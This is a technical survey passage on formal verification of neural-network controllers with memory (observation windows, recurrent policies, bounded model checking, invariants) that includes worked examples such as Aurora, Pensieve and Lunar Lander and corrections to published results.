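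A window that also stores past actions can carry information forward indefinitely, while a window of observations alone can hold only what the sensors reported in the last n steps. For example, a controller that sees the newest reading and its own last action can fill on "low", drain on "high" and otherwise repeat the last action. This reproduces the original tank controller exactly, with the last action serving as the memory bit.

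In a congestion control task that Pan and colleagues describe, a controller uses old information to decide how fast a computer should send data into a network. The link has a fixed but unknown bandwidth, and a transmission succeeds if the sending rate is below it. In the version without jitter, the controller stores bounds on the bandwidth. It probes while it has only a lower bound, then uses the upper bound it has inferred. A window would lose a probe's result after n steps, and the controller would have to probe again unless later readings happened to reveal the same bound. With jitter, the controller has to store different information, even though the safety goal is the same.

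### whiRL: copies of the network joined by shifts

Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, treated the network's input, including its stored measurements, as the state of a system that moves from step to step. They tested only the shortest possible runs, which reduce to checking one decision. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, extended the approach to longer runs with the whiRL tool.

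In whiRL, the state s is everything the network receives: the window and any other inputs. The user supplies a condition I for starting states, a relation T between each state and its possible successors, and a condition for bad states (B) or good ones (G). whiRL makes k copies of the network, one per step, and joins them into a single larger network. It then passes this network to Marabou together with the constraints. Every query contains the same description of a run:

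Run = I(s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ)

The rest of the formula depends on the type of property:

- Safety: Run ∧ (B(s₁) ∨ … ∨ B(sₖ))
- Liveness: Run ∧ ¬G(s₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(sₖ) ∧ (sₖ = s₁ ∨ … ∨ sₖ = sₖ₋₁)
- Bounded liveness: Run ∧ ¬G(sₗ) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(sₖ)

A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, so only an infinite run can violate it. The solver looks for a finite run that returns to an earlier state without passing through a good one, since the system could repeat that loop forever. This search misses infinite runs that never repeat a state. It also cannot work if the input includes a countdown, because then no state recurs. The bounded version does not require a loop and looks for a run in which no state from number l onward is good.

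The shift constraint is especially effective for loops. In a loop of length two, the window must alternate between two observations (a, b, a, b, ...), so the solver has only two observations to choose, however long the window is.

Copying the network still requires a lot of computation, because k copies have k times as many ReLU units. Aurora's network has 48 hidden units, so eight steps require 384.

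### Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM

Aurora is a congestion controller that reads three values for each of its last ten steps: the latency gradient (whether delays are growing), the latency ratio (the delay divided by the lowest delay seen so far) and the sending ratio (packets sent divided by packets that arrive). A positive output raises the sending rate, a negative output lowers it, and zero leaves it unchanged. Eliyahu and colleagues replaced the original network's tanh units with ReLUs and retrained it, and the new network reached a similar reward.

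Any window can be a starting state, because a congestion controller should recover from any situation. The four properties concern two kinds of history, excellent conditions and high loss. In excellent conditions, all ten gradients are within 0.01 of zero, all latency ratios are at most 1.01 and all sending ratios equal 1. With high loss, latency is equally low but every sending ratio is at least 2, so at least half the packets are lost. This can happen on links with little room to queue packets.

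whiRL found two violations within seconds. In excellent conditions, Aurora can keep lowering its rate until it reaches the minimum and then stay there. The sending rate is not among the network's inputs, so the state can repeat while the real rate keeps falling. With high and fluctuating loss, Aurora can also leave its rate unchanged when it should lower it. For the weaker requirement that Aurora must eventually lower its rate under high loss, whiRL found no violation up to k = 8. These queries took seconds up to k = 3, minutes up to k = 6 and hours for k = 7 and 8. At k = 9 and 10 they reached the limit of 24 hours.

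Pensieve chooses the resolution of the next four-second chunk of a video. Its inputs include the throughput and download time of the last eight chunks, the amount of video in the buffer and the number of chunks left. Because the number of chunks left counts down, Eliyahu and colleagues used bounded liveness. They also fixed the starting window so that one chunk has arrived and all older entries are zero.

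For every k from 2 to 8, whiRL found a short video that Pensieve downloads at the lowest resolution after the first chunk, even though conditions are good. It found no case of the opposite failure, in which Pensieve chooses higher resolutions throughout while downloads are slow and the buffer is almost empty. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the reward penalizes interruptions much more strongly than poor picture quality. Running time rose from a few seconds at k = 2 to about an hour at k = 8.

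Pensieve's window also introduces a nonlinear constraint, which the shift constraint cannot remove. A chunk's size equals its throughput times its download time, and both are unknown. Eliyahu and colleagues avoided multiplying two unknowns by fixing one of them in their queries.

DeepRM assigns computing jobs to a cluster based on the current resources and queue, without a window of past observations. Within seconds, whiRL found violations of three of DeepRM's four safety properties at k = 1. For example, DeepRM could try to schedule jobs when no resources were free. Eliyahu and colleagues say they proved the first property, which requires DeepRM to schedule something when five small jobs are waiting and half the resources are free. But their explanation of the result describes the second property, which concerns one large job in an empty cluster. Later work supports the claim that they proved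 the first property.

### Proofs without a time limit, and a correction

A search up to k steps can find violations but cannot rule out longer ones. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added k-induction to whiRL to prove properties for runs of any length. For a liveness property, the solver looks for k successive states, starting anywhere, none of which is good:

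T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬G(s₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(sₖ)

If there is no solution, every run reaches a good state at least once in any k successive steps. If there is a solution, it may start from a state that never occurs, so the tool increases k and tries again. Agreement between neighbouring windows matters even more here because the starting window is unconstrained.

Amir and colleagues report two such proofs for Aurora, one that it eventually raises its rate in excellent conditions (k = 2, a few seconds) and one that it eventually lowers its rate under high loss (k = 5, about 4.5 hours). For the same network and limits, the first result contradicts the earlier violation. A loop without good states can be repeated to give a run of any length without good states, so the query for k = 2 would have had a solution.

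In *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024) rechecked the four Aurora properties with their own tool, Reinfier, which can use several solvers.

| Aurora property | Eliyahu and colleagues | Amir and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent conditions: eventually changes its rate | no violation up to k = 10 | not reported | proved |
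| Excellent conditions: eventually raises its rate | violated at k = 2 | proved with k = 2 | violated |
| High loss: lowers its rate at once | violated at k = 1 | not reported | violated |
| High loss: eventually lowers its rate | no violation up to k = 8 | proved with k = 5 | violated |

Yang and colleagues report that whiRL's developers confirmed the mistake about the last property. They attribute it to an incorrect encoding of the property, not to the solver. So neither of the two unlimited proofs for Aurora should count as established. The violations are more reliable, since anyone can check one by running the network on the reported inputs.

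The follow-up studies also suggest which features of the window Aurora responds to. Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora to about the same reward and looked for histories of high loss under which each failed to lower its rate. Some copies failed only if the highest sending ratio in the window was at least twice the lowest. Other copies responded to the absolute values. Yang and colleagues capped the sending ratio at 100 and found that Aurora always lowers its rate if all ten ratios are above about 50.11. Because this threshold is almost exactly half the cap, their network seems to be of the first type, which lowers its rate when high loss is steady but can fail to when the loss fluctuates.

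Amir and colleagues proved that Pensieve does not choose the highest resolution in poor conditions. The proof needed only k = 1 and took about 20 minutes, but it covers only histories in which all eight download times are equal to each other and to one of the 111 values from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds. It does not cover, for example, a connection whose download times alternate between 5 and 12 seconds.

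Letting resource use take any value gives a broader result for DeepRM. Whenever the queue contains five identical jobs, either all small or all large, DeepRM scores "schedule job 2" above "wait". The first of the original properties therefore holds, and both properties that require DeepRM to wait when the cluster is full fail. The same technique can show how much of a window a policy needs to satisfy a property. If the property still holds when the five oldest observations can take any values, the policy needs only the five newest.

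### Programs that read the window

A short program can replace the network. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for programs that imitate a neural policy trained to drive a simulated racing car. The programs read the history through two operations. "Peek" returns a single past reading, such as the newest or the one before it. "Fold" combines a series of readings, for example by adding them up. Histories vary in length, so fold covers only a fixed number of recent readings, five in the driving experiments.

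One program sets the acceleration from the engine speed r, with r₀ as the newest reading and r₄ as the oldest. The target speed g is 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise:

a = 3.97·(g − r₀) + 0.01·[(g − r₀) + … + (g − r₄)] + 48.79·(r₁ − r₀)

The fold is the sum in square brackets. Writing it out and collecting terms gives, for g = 0.44,

a = 1.7688 − 52.77·r₀ + 48.78·r₁ − 0.01·(r₂ + r₃ + r₄)

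For g = 0.40, only the constant changes, to 1.608. The whole policy consists of two linear formulas and one case distinction, which is far easier for a solver to handle than the original network with its three layers of 600 units. The program is slower than the network, taking about 62 seconds per lap instead of 54 on the easier course and 159 instead of 110 on the harder one. But it completed all four unfamiliar tracks on which the networks crashed.

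Verma and colleagues proved that if six successive changes in engine speed add up to less than 0.006, two successive acceleration commands differ by less than 0.49. A hand calculation with the expanded formula confirms this. The changes in engine speed can alter the command by at most 52.77 × 0.006, or about 0.317, and a switch of target adds at most 0.161, for a total of 0.478. Verma and colleagues also proved that for all sensor values in the normal range, the acceleration command stays between −54.53 and 53.03, and the steering command stays below 101.08 in magnitude. These limits have little practical use because the simulator cuts off commands well before they reach such values.

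A second smoothness result appears to be wrong. It limits the change in steering to 0.11 when the changes in the car's position add up to less than 0.006. In the steering program for the harder track, the newest position reading has a coefficient of −51, so if the position holds steady and then shifts by 0.005, the command changes by 0.255. The other published steering program also exceeds the limit. The 0.11 figure is probably the error, because the coefficients for the harder track give exactly the published bound of 101.08.

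These proofs cover only the program's outputs, not the car's motion, so they cannot show that the car stays on the track.

A window of five past readings is bounded, because each reading lies between 0 and 1. A running total of all past errors would need only one variable S and the linear update S′ = S + (g − r), but S can grow without limit, so the verifier would have to find out which values of S can occur. This is a practical reason to prefer a window even when a smaller memory state would do the same job.

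### Newer work on windows

In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) give two copies of a network slightly different versions of the same input, rather than using the copies to represent successive steps. The solver then checks whether the two decisions differ in an unacceptable way. For example, one property forbids Pensieve from choosing a much lower resolution when the measured throughput is slightly higher. The solver receives one query for each pair of decisions that would violate the property, and has ten minutes to answer each query.

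Zangooei and colleagues keep Pensieve's window at eight but shorten Aurora's from ten steps to three, which reduces its inputs from 30 to nine. They point out that Aurora's developers had found two steps worked about as well as ten.

The two tested versions of Pensieve, with about 27,000 and 103,000 parameters, earned nearly the same reward, but the solvers left about 45% fewer throughput-property queries undecided for the smaller one. The solvers decided most queries when the inputs covered only the middle 60% or 80% of their ranges, and the undecided share rose as coverage approached 100%. The choice of solver also mattered. For the larger network, about 60% of the queries that either solver decided were decided by only one of the two. Marabou could not be used because it does not support the way Pensieve splits its input into groups.

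An advantage of windows is that a property can refer to a trend. Suppose x₁ is the newest of k bandwidth measurements and the designer wants to exclude histories in which the older ones rose steadily. One extra condition is enough:

xₖ ≥ xₖ₋₁ ∨ xₖ₋₁ ≥ xₖ₋₂ ∨ … ∨ x₃ ≥ x₂

With a trained hidden vector, nobody would know which entries to compare.

According to *CCLab* (2026), Canopy makes verification part of training for learned congestion controllers, which can become unstable on unfamiliar inputs. Canopy builds on designs such as Orca, in which a learned agent periodically adjusts the window of a conventional controller (here "window" means the amount of data in transit, not a list of observations).

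### Histories that cannot happen

The shift constraint makes successive windows agree, but it still allows a first window that no real run produces. Suppose the controller for the tank with six stored readings fills if all six are "mid". In real runs the tank reverses only at levels 2 and 8. If the only constraint on the starting window is that its newest reading matches the level, the solver can start at level 6 with a window of "high" followed by five "mid" readings. The controller drains, the "high" drops out of the window, and at level 5 the tank starts to rise again. This counterexample is spurious, because a tank that read "high" five readings ago and has drained since is at level 3, not 6.

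Zangooei and colleagues reply that extra histories don't invalidate a safety proof, and Eliyahu and colleagues make the same argument for transitions that are too permissive. This is true of any over-approximation, but it only helps when the solver finds no violation. When the solver does find one, someone has to check whether the history is possible. If it isn't, Zangooei and colleagues suggest narrowing the input limits, but the new limits must not exclude any possible history. The Pensieve proof with eight equal download times shows how much narrowing can exclude.

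A better solution is to describe the real start, as Eliyahu and colleagues did for Pensieve by setting the older entries to zero. A longer run also helps if the formula models the environment. After six steps, every reading in the tank's window comes from a level that the formula computed. Aurora's successor constraint, however, contains the shift but no link capacity or queue, so the new statistics can take any values within their limits. Even after ten steps, the window may hold a history that no network link would produce. The formula therefore doesn't show that a real link could cause the fluctuations in the high-loss violation while its latency stays at the minimum.

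### Memory outside the window

Aurora also depends on history that its window does not contain. The latency ratio divides the current delay by the lowest delay since the connection began, which may have occurred thousands of steps ago. Suppose two connections have had a delay of 40 milliseconds for the last ten steps, but the first once had a delay of 20 and the second has never had one below 40. The first connection's latency ratios for those steps are all 2 and the second's are all 1, so Aurora receives different inputs and may act differently.

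For a proof about a single decision, this causes no problem as long as the formula allows every latency ratio that can occur. A closed-loop proof that computes delays from a model of the link also needs the minimum, which becomes one more memory variable:

M′ = min(M, L′)

Here L′ is the new delay and M is the lowest delay so far. The minimum is easy to encode with one case distinction. The ratio L′/M′ is harder because dividing one unknown by another is nonlinear. Updating the sending rate is also nonlinear, since Aurora's output changes the rate by a percentage and the new rate therefore involves a product of the old rate and the output. The rate also depends on every earlier action. A formula to show that Aurora never overloads a link would have to carry both the rate and the minimum from step to step, alongside the window.

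## Unrolling a recurrent policy over a fixed number of steps

A window drops each observation after a fixed number of steps. A recurrent network can keep a trace of its first observation for the whole run, but a designer can't simply write down which hidden vectors will occur. Unrolling gets around this for short runs. The verifier begins with the hidden vector that the controller begins with, usually all zeros, and the formula computes every later vector from it. Let s be the joint state, made up of the environment state x and the hidden vector h. The search for a violation after k steps is then

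Start(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ Bad(sₖ)

In the tank example, this formula starts at level 5 with m = fill, so the spurious pair (8, fill) that spoiled the one-step query cannot arise.

If the policy uses ReLU units and the environment is piecewise-linear, the formula's solutions are exactly the runs of the system that end in a violation at step k. Every counterexample is therefore real, and an "unsatisfiable" result is a proof for that number of steps. The proof does not extend to step k + 1, and the steps count from when the controller's memory is reset. To cover ten steps in the middle of a long run, a designer has to leave the starting memory vector unconstrained, which allows spurious memories again.

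### Turning the recurrent network into a feedforward one

Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, were the first to verify recurrent agents in a closed loop. Their recurrent layer computes

hₜ = ReLU(W·hₜ₋₁ + U·oₜ), with h₀ = 0

and a further layer turns the last hidden vector into the action. Verifiers at the time handled only feedforward networks, so they converted the recurrent network into one. For a history of n observations, the converted network has one hidden layer per step, each with its own copy of W.

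A feedforward network receives all its inputs at the input layer, but the fifth observation isn't used until the fifth layer. Each layer therefore needs extra units to pass along the observations that later layers will use. Akintunde and colleagues propose two versions. "Input on start" multiplies every observation by U immediately and passes the products along. "Input on demand" passes the raw observations along and multiplies each one by U at the layer that uses it.

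Akintunde and colleagues prove that both versions give the same output as the recurrent network on every sequence of length n. This holds only if the units that pass values along are linear. Suppose the memory contributes 2 to a hidden unit and the new observation contributes −1, so the unit should output 1. If a ReLU clips the −1 to 0 before it reaches the unit, the output is 2. The paper defines its feedforward networks as having ReLUs in every hidden layer, so anyone who rebuilds the construction has to exempt the units that pass values along. If a tool accepts only ReLUs, each value v can be passed along as a pair, ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v), whose difference is v.

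The size of the formula is a more serious problem. At each step of the closed loop, the procedure adds a complete new network that reads every observation so far. The network for step 8 therefore recomputes seven hidden vectors that earlier networks already computed. Eight steps need 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 copies of the recurrent layer, although eight would be enough, and the observations waiting to be read make the formula larger still.

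| Steps | Variables, input on start | Variables, input on demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 | 273 |
| 2 | 736 | 620 |
| 4 | 2,494 | 1,590 |
| 8 | 11,130 | 4,970 |

Eight copies of the one-step formula would contain 2,184 variables. The published counts for one to eight steps fit a cubic polynomial exactly in both versions. Cubic growth is expected because the number of networks, the number of layers in each network, and the number of observations waiting in each layer all grow with the horizon.

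The test task was Pendulum, a standard task in which the controller keeps a pendulum upright with small pushes. The policy had 16 hidden units and chose between forces of −1 and 1. The pendulum started at most π/64 to the right of vertical with an angular velocity between 0 and 0.3, and the solver checked whether it could be more than ε to the left of vertical after n steps. Akintunde and colleagues replaced the equations of motion with a ReLU network that approximates them, so their results are exact for the approximation but not for the original simulator.

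At eight steps, the MILP solver Gurobi took 240 to 693 seconds with input on start and about 0.7 seconds with input on demand. In Akintunde and colleagues' table, input on demand is slightly slower in five of the two- and three-step queries and always faster from four steps on, although they say it was faster in every case.

The times do not rise steadily with n, because finding one bad run can take much less work than ruling out all of them. For ε = π/70, the time for input on demand fell from 0.25 seconds at two steps to 0.13 seconds at three, where the solver found a violation. In that run, the pendulum starts upright and at rest, the policy applies −1 at every step, and the pendulum ends 0.046 radians to the left. The policy lets the pendulum keep falling instead of pushing back, so the designer can see what to fix in retraining.

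Akintunde and colleagues used MILP but point out that an SMT solver could take the same constraints.

### Reusing the previous hidden vector

The duplicated networks are unnecessary because the hidden vector from step t − 1 is already a variable in the formula. Step t needs only one new copy of the recurrent layer, with that variable as an input. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) introduced this direct encoding, which also handles networks with several recurrent layers and environments that can respond to an action in more than one way.

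Their pseudocode describes the reachable environment states, hidden vectors and actions as separate sets and computes each step from these sets. Taken literally, this combines the state of one run with the memory of another. Suppose the tank can start at level 6 or level 7, in both cases with m = fill. After one step it is at (7, fill) or (8, drain). The separate sets are {7, 8} for the level and {fill, drain} for the memory, so they also allow (8, fill), which leads to the spurious overflow at level 9. The later version by Hosseini and colleagues prevents this by collecting pairs of environment state and hidden vector.

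They prove that the formula now grows linearly with the number of steps. If one step needs m variables of a given kind, t steps need at most (t + 1)·m. Solving the formula can still take exponential time. If each step has N ReLUs whose input sign is not known in advance, k steps have N·k such ReLUs and up to 2ᴺᵏ combinations of signs, so each further step multiplies the worst case by 2ᴺ. A policy with 64 recurrent units has up to 640 such ReLUs over ten steps, before counting those in the environment model. Solvers usually rule out most combinations in large groups, but this is not guaranteed.

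### Cheap bounds first, exact search second

The 2025 method of Hosseini and colleagues is designed to avoid the search or at least shrink it. It first runs bound propagation, which stores a lower and an upper bound for every variable and computes each step's bounds from those of the previous step. This is very fast and covers every possible behaviour, but it over-approximates, so the bounds can also allow behaviours that never occur.

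Their small example shows how far off it can be. The network receives two numbers o₁ and o₂ between 0 and 1 at each step and has one memory variable z, which starts at 0:

y₁ = ReLU(o₂ − o₁)

y₂ = ReLU(o₁ + o₂)

z′ = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z)

The property is z ≤ 2. The input ranges put y₁ between 0 and 1 and y₂ between 0 and 2, so y₁ − y₂ is at most 1. Bound propagation therefore raises the upper bound on z by 1 at each step, giving z ≤ 1 after one step, z ≤ 2 after two and z ≤ 3 after three. This proves the property for the first two steps but not for the third.

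z always stays at 0, because y₁ − y₂ is never positive. Since o₁ + o₂ is never negative, y₂ always equals o₁ + o₂. If o₂ ≥ o₁, then y₁ − y₂ = (o₂ − o₁) − (o₁ + o₂) = −2o₁. If o₂ < o₁, then y₁ = 0 and y₁ − y₂ = −(o₁ + o₂). Bound propagation misses this because it treats y₁ and y₂ as unrelated. It therefore allows y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0 together, although y₁ = 1 requires o₁ = 0 and o₂ = 1, which makes y₂ = 1. The recurrent connection then adds the same error again at every step. Marzari and colleagues describe the same weakness in bound-based analysis of memoryless controllers, where the bounds also get looser as the horizon grows.

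When the bounds don't prove the property, the method builds the exact MILP formula and uses the bounds to simplify it. In this example, the input of y₂ is never negative under these bounds, so its ReLU can be replaced with the sum o₁ + o₂, which removes one switch per step. Hosseini and colleagues call this adaptive splitting. The formula stays exact because a valid bound excludes only switch settings that no run uses.

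The bound check, as printed, can accept an inequality that does not always hold. To confirm an inequality such as c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ ≤ d, it tests only the point where all variables are at their lower bounds and the point where all are at their upper bounds. If the coefficients have different signs, the left side can be largest at another corner. With both variables between 0 and 1, x₁ − x₂ is 0 at both tested points but 1 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, so the check would wrongly accept x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. The correct test uses a variable's upper bound if its coefficient is positive and its lower bound if the coefficient is negative. The published results that rely on bounds alone are unaffected because they concern a single variable, the angle of a spacecraft.

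### The Lunar Lander comparison

That spacecraft is from Lunar Lander, a simulated landing in variable wind. The policy has two recurrent layers of 32 units and picks one of four actions: fire the main engine, fire one of two side engines, or do nothing. It receives the craft's position and angle and whether each leg touches the ground, but no velocities, so it can only judge the craft's speed by remembering earlier observations.

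Hosseini and colleagues compared the three methods on whether the angle is within a given bound after exactly t steps. The times for a bound of π/30, in seconds, were:

| Step t | Conversion to a feedforward network | Direct encoding | Direct encoding with bounds and splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
| 2 | 195.3 | 12.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1,728.7 | 49.1 | 33.3 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
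| 6 | over 10,000 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| 8 | over 10,000 | 335.9 | 193.4 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

Reusing the hidden vector gives the largest speedup, a factor of 111 at step 5. Bounds and splitting then cut the remaining time by a third at step 5 and by about 70% at step 10. Across the three angle bounds that Hosseini and colleagues tested, the full method is 3.5 to 4.1 times as fast as the plain direct encoding at step 10, and 2.0 to 3.3 times as fast at step 9. These figures do not support their description of the gain from bounds and splitting as around an order of magnitude at larger steps. That gain exceeds a factor of ten only in the first few steps, where bound propagation alone can answer the query.

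One entry in their table must be a mistake. At step 3, bound propagation alone is listed as proving the tightest angle bound, π/30, but not the looser ones, π/20 and π/10. The propagated bounds do not depend on the property being checked, so any range that fits within π/30 also fits within the other two.

Each entry covers the angle at a single step. Covering steps 1 to 10 takes ten queries, or about 18 minutes in total for π/30 with the full method. One larger query that joins the steps with "or" would also work. From step 4 on, the full method's time per query grows by a factor of about 1.5 with each step. At that rate, a query would reach the 10,000-second limit at around step 18, and a landing takes far more steps than that.

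### Several agents with memory

The same encoding extends to several agents by giving each its own hidden vector, action constraint and memory-update constraint, with one successor constraint that takes all the actions together. Hosseini and colleagues tested teams of two and four in Simple Spread, where agents on a plane must cover a set of landmarks without colliding. Each agent's network had two recurrent layers of eight units, and each agent could start anywhere in a square with sides of length 2.

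Two properties concerned the first agent, each with a time limit t of up to nine steps. The recurring property requires that, from each of the first t steps, the agent is at a landmark again within t steps. The lasting property requires the agent to stay at landmarks for t consecutive steps, starting within the first t steps. Running time grew almost exponentially with t, and bound propagation alone settled none of the queries.

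Hosseini and colleagues report that the lasting property holds and the recurring one fails, but these results contradict each other. A stay of t steps that begins in the first t steps overlaps every other stretch of t steps that also begins in those steps, so any run with the lasting property also has the recurring one. They probably swapped the two labels, since their text introduces the properties in the opposite order from the formulas. With the labels exchanged, the agent would keep returning to landmarks without always staying, which is possible.

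### Hybrid zonotopes: storing the reachable set

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) computes the set of all states the system can be in after each step, instead of checking for one violation at a time. It stores each set as a hybrid zonotope. This is the set of points that a linear expression produces from continuous variables between −1 and 1 and binary variables equal to −1 or 1, subject to linear equations on those variables. The binary variables let one hybrid zonotope describe a set made of several separate pieces, as the output of a ReLU network often is.

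With a recurrent policy, as with the tank, a method that stores states and memories separately can combine values from different runs. Zhang and Xu avoid this by making the two sets share the equations that trace each value back to the initial state. When they join the set of old hidden vectors to the set of new inputs, the shared equations leave only pairs that come from the same initial state. They also keep pairs of initial and latest states, so the result shows which latest states each initial state leads to.

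The method, described as working without unrolling, avoids building a large feedforward network, but the description of the set still grows with the horizon. If N ReLUs up to a given step can be either on or off, the set needs 4N more continuous variables, N more binary variables and 3N more equations. A safety check over T steps takes T − 1 MILP queries. The number of binary choices is essentially the same as in the direct encoding with adaptive splitting.

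Zhang and Xu's example has two carts connected by springs and dampers. One recurrent network with four memory units imitates the carts, and another with eight imitates an existing controller, so the "environment" also has a learned memory. For steps 2 to 5, the numbers of undecided ReLUs were 3, 5, 6 and 9. The exact set at step 5 therefore adds 36 continuous variables, 9 binary variables and 27 equations. Zhang and Xu give no running times, so their method cannot be compared with the Lunar Lander figures. An example with twelve memory units also provides little evidence about larger policies.

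The method has two features that the formulas above lack. The first is a limit on the number of binary variables. If a ReLU's input lies between α < 0 and β > 0, replacing its graph with the enclosing triangle adds an area of −αβ/2. Zhang and Xu rank the undecided ReLUs of all layers and steps by this area, encode those with the largest areas exactly and replace the rest with triangles. With nine ReLUs encoded exactly, the carts' sets are exact, and with two they are visibly larger but still contain every reachable state. Raising the limit never makes the sets larger, so a user can start with a low limit and raise it only if the check fails.

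The method also works backwards. Given an unsafe region, it returns every initial state that leads there in a chosen number of steps, whereas a solver would return a single example. In the cart example, Zhang and Xu use this to find every initial state that reaches an unsafe region at step 5. They then define the set of unsafe runs as every combination of one state from each step's set, which again mixes states from different runs. Their general definition correctly requires each state to follow from the one before.

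### Looking for loops

A liveness property, such as a pendulum eventually swinging upright, holds if every run reaches the goal within k steps. Akintunde and colleagues check this by extending the formula one step at a time, each time adding the constraint that the run has not yet reached the goal. Once the formula has no solution, no run can avoid the goal for that many steps.

To refute a liveness property, the solver can look for a loop that avoids the goal, as in whiRL's liveness query:

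Start(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₜ₋₁, sₜ) ∧ ¬Goal(s₀) ∧ … ∧ ¬Goal(sₜ) ∧ (sₜ = s₀ ∨ … ∨ sₜ = sₜ₋₁)

The state s now has to include the hidden vector, and the tank shows what goes wrong otherwise. Starting at level 5 with m = fill, its levels are

5, 6, 7, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2

Suppose the requirement is that the level eventually reaches 2. The tank returns to level 5 after six steps without having reached 2. A solver that compares only levels would wrongly report a loop here, because the joint state has changed from (5, fill) to (5, drain). The level then falls to 2 at step 9, and the first joint state to repeat is (5, fill) at step 12.

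Hosseini and colleagues include the hidden vector, and their text correctly defines a loop as a single run that visits the same joint state twice. Their printed Algorithm 3 tests a weaker condition. It computes the set of joint states the system can be in after each step without having met the goal, and reports that the requirement fails if the sets for two different steps share any state.

A counter shows the error. Let x′ = x + 1, let x start at 0 or 1, and let the goal be x ≥ 10. Every run reaches the goal within ten steps. The algorithm starts with the set {0, 1} and computes {1, 2} for the next step. Both sets contain 1, so it reports that some run never reaches 10. But one run starts at 1, while the other starts at 0 and reaches 1 a step later. Neither run repeats a value. The published proof makes the same mistake by assuming that when a state belongs to both sets, a single run visits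 it both times.

Hosseini and colleagues warn against using bound propagation in this algorithm, because over-approximated sets can overlap when the exact sets do not. The counter's sets overlap even though they are exact. The test is valid if the system is deterministic and has only one possible initial state, since each set then contains at most one state.

Equating two states of the same run, as in the formula above, fixes this problem. For the counter, xₜ = x₀ + t, so x never has the same value at two different steps, and the solver correctly finds no loop. The fix adds only a linear equation for each entry of the joint state and a choice among t earlier steps to the formula.

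The front page of *Vern*, Hosseini and colleagues' code repository, describes the tool as a verifier for networks with memory but gives no details of the loop test, so it is unclear whether the experiments used the correct test.

Those experiments again used Pendulum, but now required the free end to eventually rise to a height of at least 1 − ε. They tested three recurrent policies at four values of ε from 0.15 down to 0.01, searching up to 20 steps. Each query took between about 30 seconds and three minutes for the policy with 10 units, and 2,156 to 6,903 seconds for the policy with 20 units. For the policy with two layers of 10, one query finished after 8,626 seconds and the other three timed out. Bound propagation alone did not settle any of the queries.

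In this experiment, a positive verdict depends only on the bounded check, but a verdict of failure depends on the loop test. The sets contain many runs because the pendulum can start in a range of positions, so two different runs could overlap by accident and be reported as a loop. This is less likely than for the counter, because the runs would have to agree in position, speed and every entry of the hidden vector. It could still happen, for instance if all the ReLU units are off in both runs, making both hidden vectors zero. Replaying a reported loop in the simulator from its first state would show whether it is real.

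Even the correct test, like whiRL's, misses runs that never repeat a state. Suppose x′ = x/2, x starts at 1 and the goal is x ≤ −1. The value keeps halving and never reaches the goal, but the search finds no loop at any depth, so the answer stays "unknown". Hidden vectors of real numbers can likewise approach a limit without ever reaching it.

Rounding causes the opposite error. MILP solvers typically accept an equation if its two sides differ by less than about one millionth. If x starts at 0 and grows by one ten-millionth per step, it eventually reaches 1, but the solver may treat the first two values as equal and report a loop. Confirming a loop requires checking it in exact arithmetic.

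## Proving safety for all time with an invariant over memory

A bounded check of ten steps says nothing about the eleventh. An inductive invariant, which is a set of joint environment and memory states, covers runs of any length with formulas about a single step. If Inv(s) is the condition for belonging to the set, none of these three queries may have a solution:

- a start outside the set: Start(s) ∧ ¬Inv(s)
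- a step that leaves the set: Inv(s) ∧ Step(s, s′) ∧ ¬Inv(s′)
- a bad state inside the set: Inv(s) ∧ Bad(s)

Every run then begins in the set and stays there, so it never reaches a bad state, however long it lasts. Only the middle query contains the policy, and one copy is enough. Finding the set is the hard part. A solution to the middle query is a step that leaves the candidate set, so that candidate has failed. The system may still be safe, because the step may begin in a state that no run reaches.

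### The tank's invariant

For the water tank, the permitted range 2 ≤ x ≤ 8 is not inductive on its own, because it admits the spurious step from (8, fill) to level 9. Two conditions on the memory repair it:

2 ≤ x ≤ 8 ∧ (x = 8 → m = drain) ∧ (x = 2 → m = fill)

The start, (5, fill), satisfies this, and no bad level does. For the middle query there are two cases:

- If m = fill, then x is not 8, so x is at most 7 and the new level is between 3 and 8. If it is 8, the sensor reads "high" and m becomes "drain", as the invariant requires.
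- If m = drain, then x is not 2, so x is at least 3 and the new level is between 2 and 7. If it is 2, the sensor reads "low" and m becomes "fill".

The invariant allows twelve pairs, and the tank visits all twelve before it repeats. An invariant may also contain states that no run reaches, as long as no step from them leaves the set.

The range alone is inductive for the version of the controller that reads the sensor, stores the result and then acts on the new memory. At level 8, that version reads "high" and drains, whatever its old memory was.

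### k-induction

Sometimes a proof needs no condition on the memory at all. For a safety property, k-induction first checks that the first k states of every run are good. It then looks for k successive good states, starting anywhere, that lead to a bad one:

Good(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Good(sₖ₋₁) ∧ Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ Bad(sₖ)

If there is no such sequence, the property holds for all time because, as Amir and colleagues explain, a violating run of any length must end with one. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) gives the same pair of queries, and the first is identical to a bounded check.

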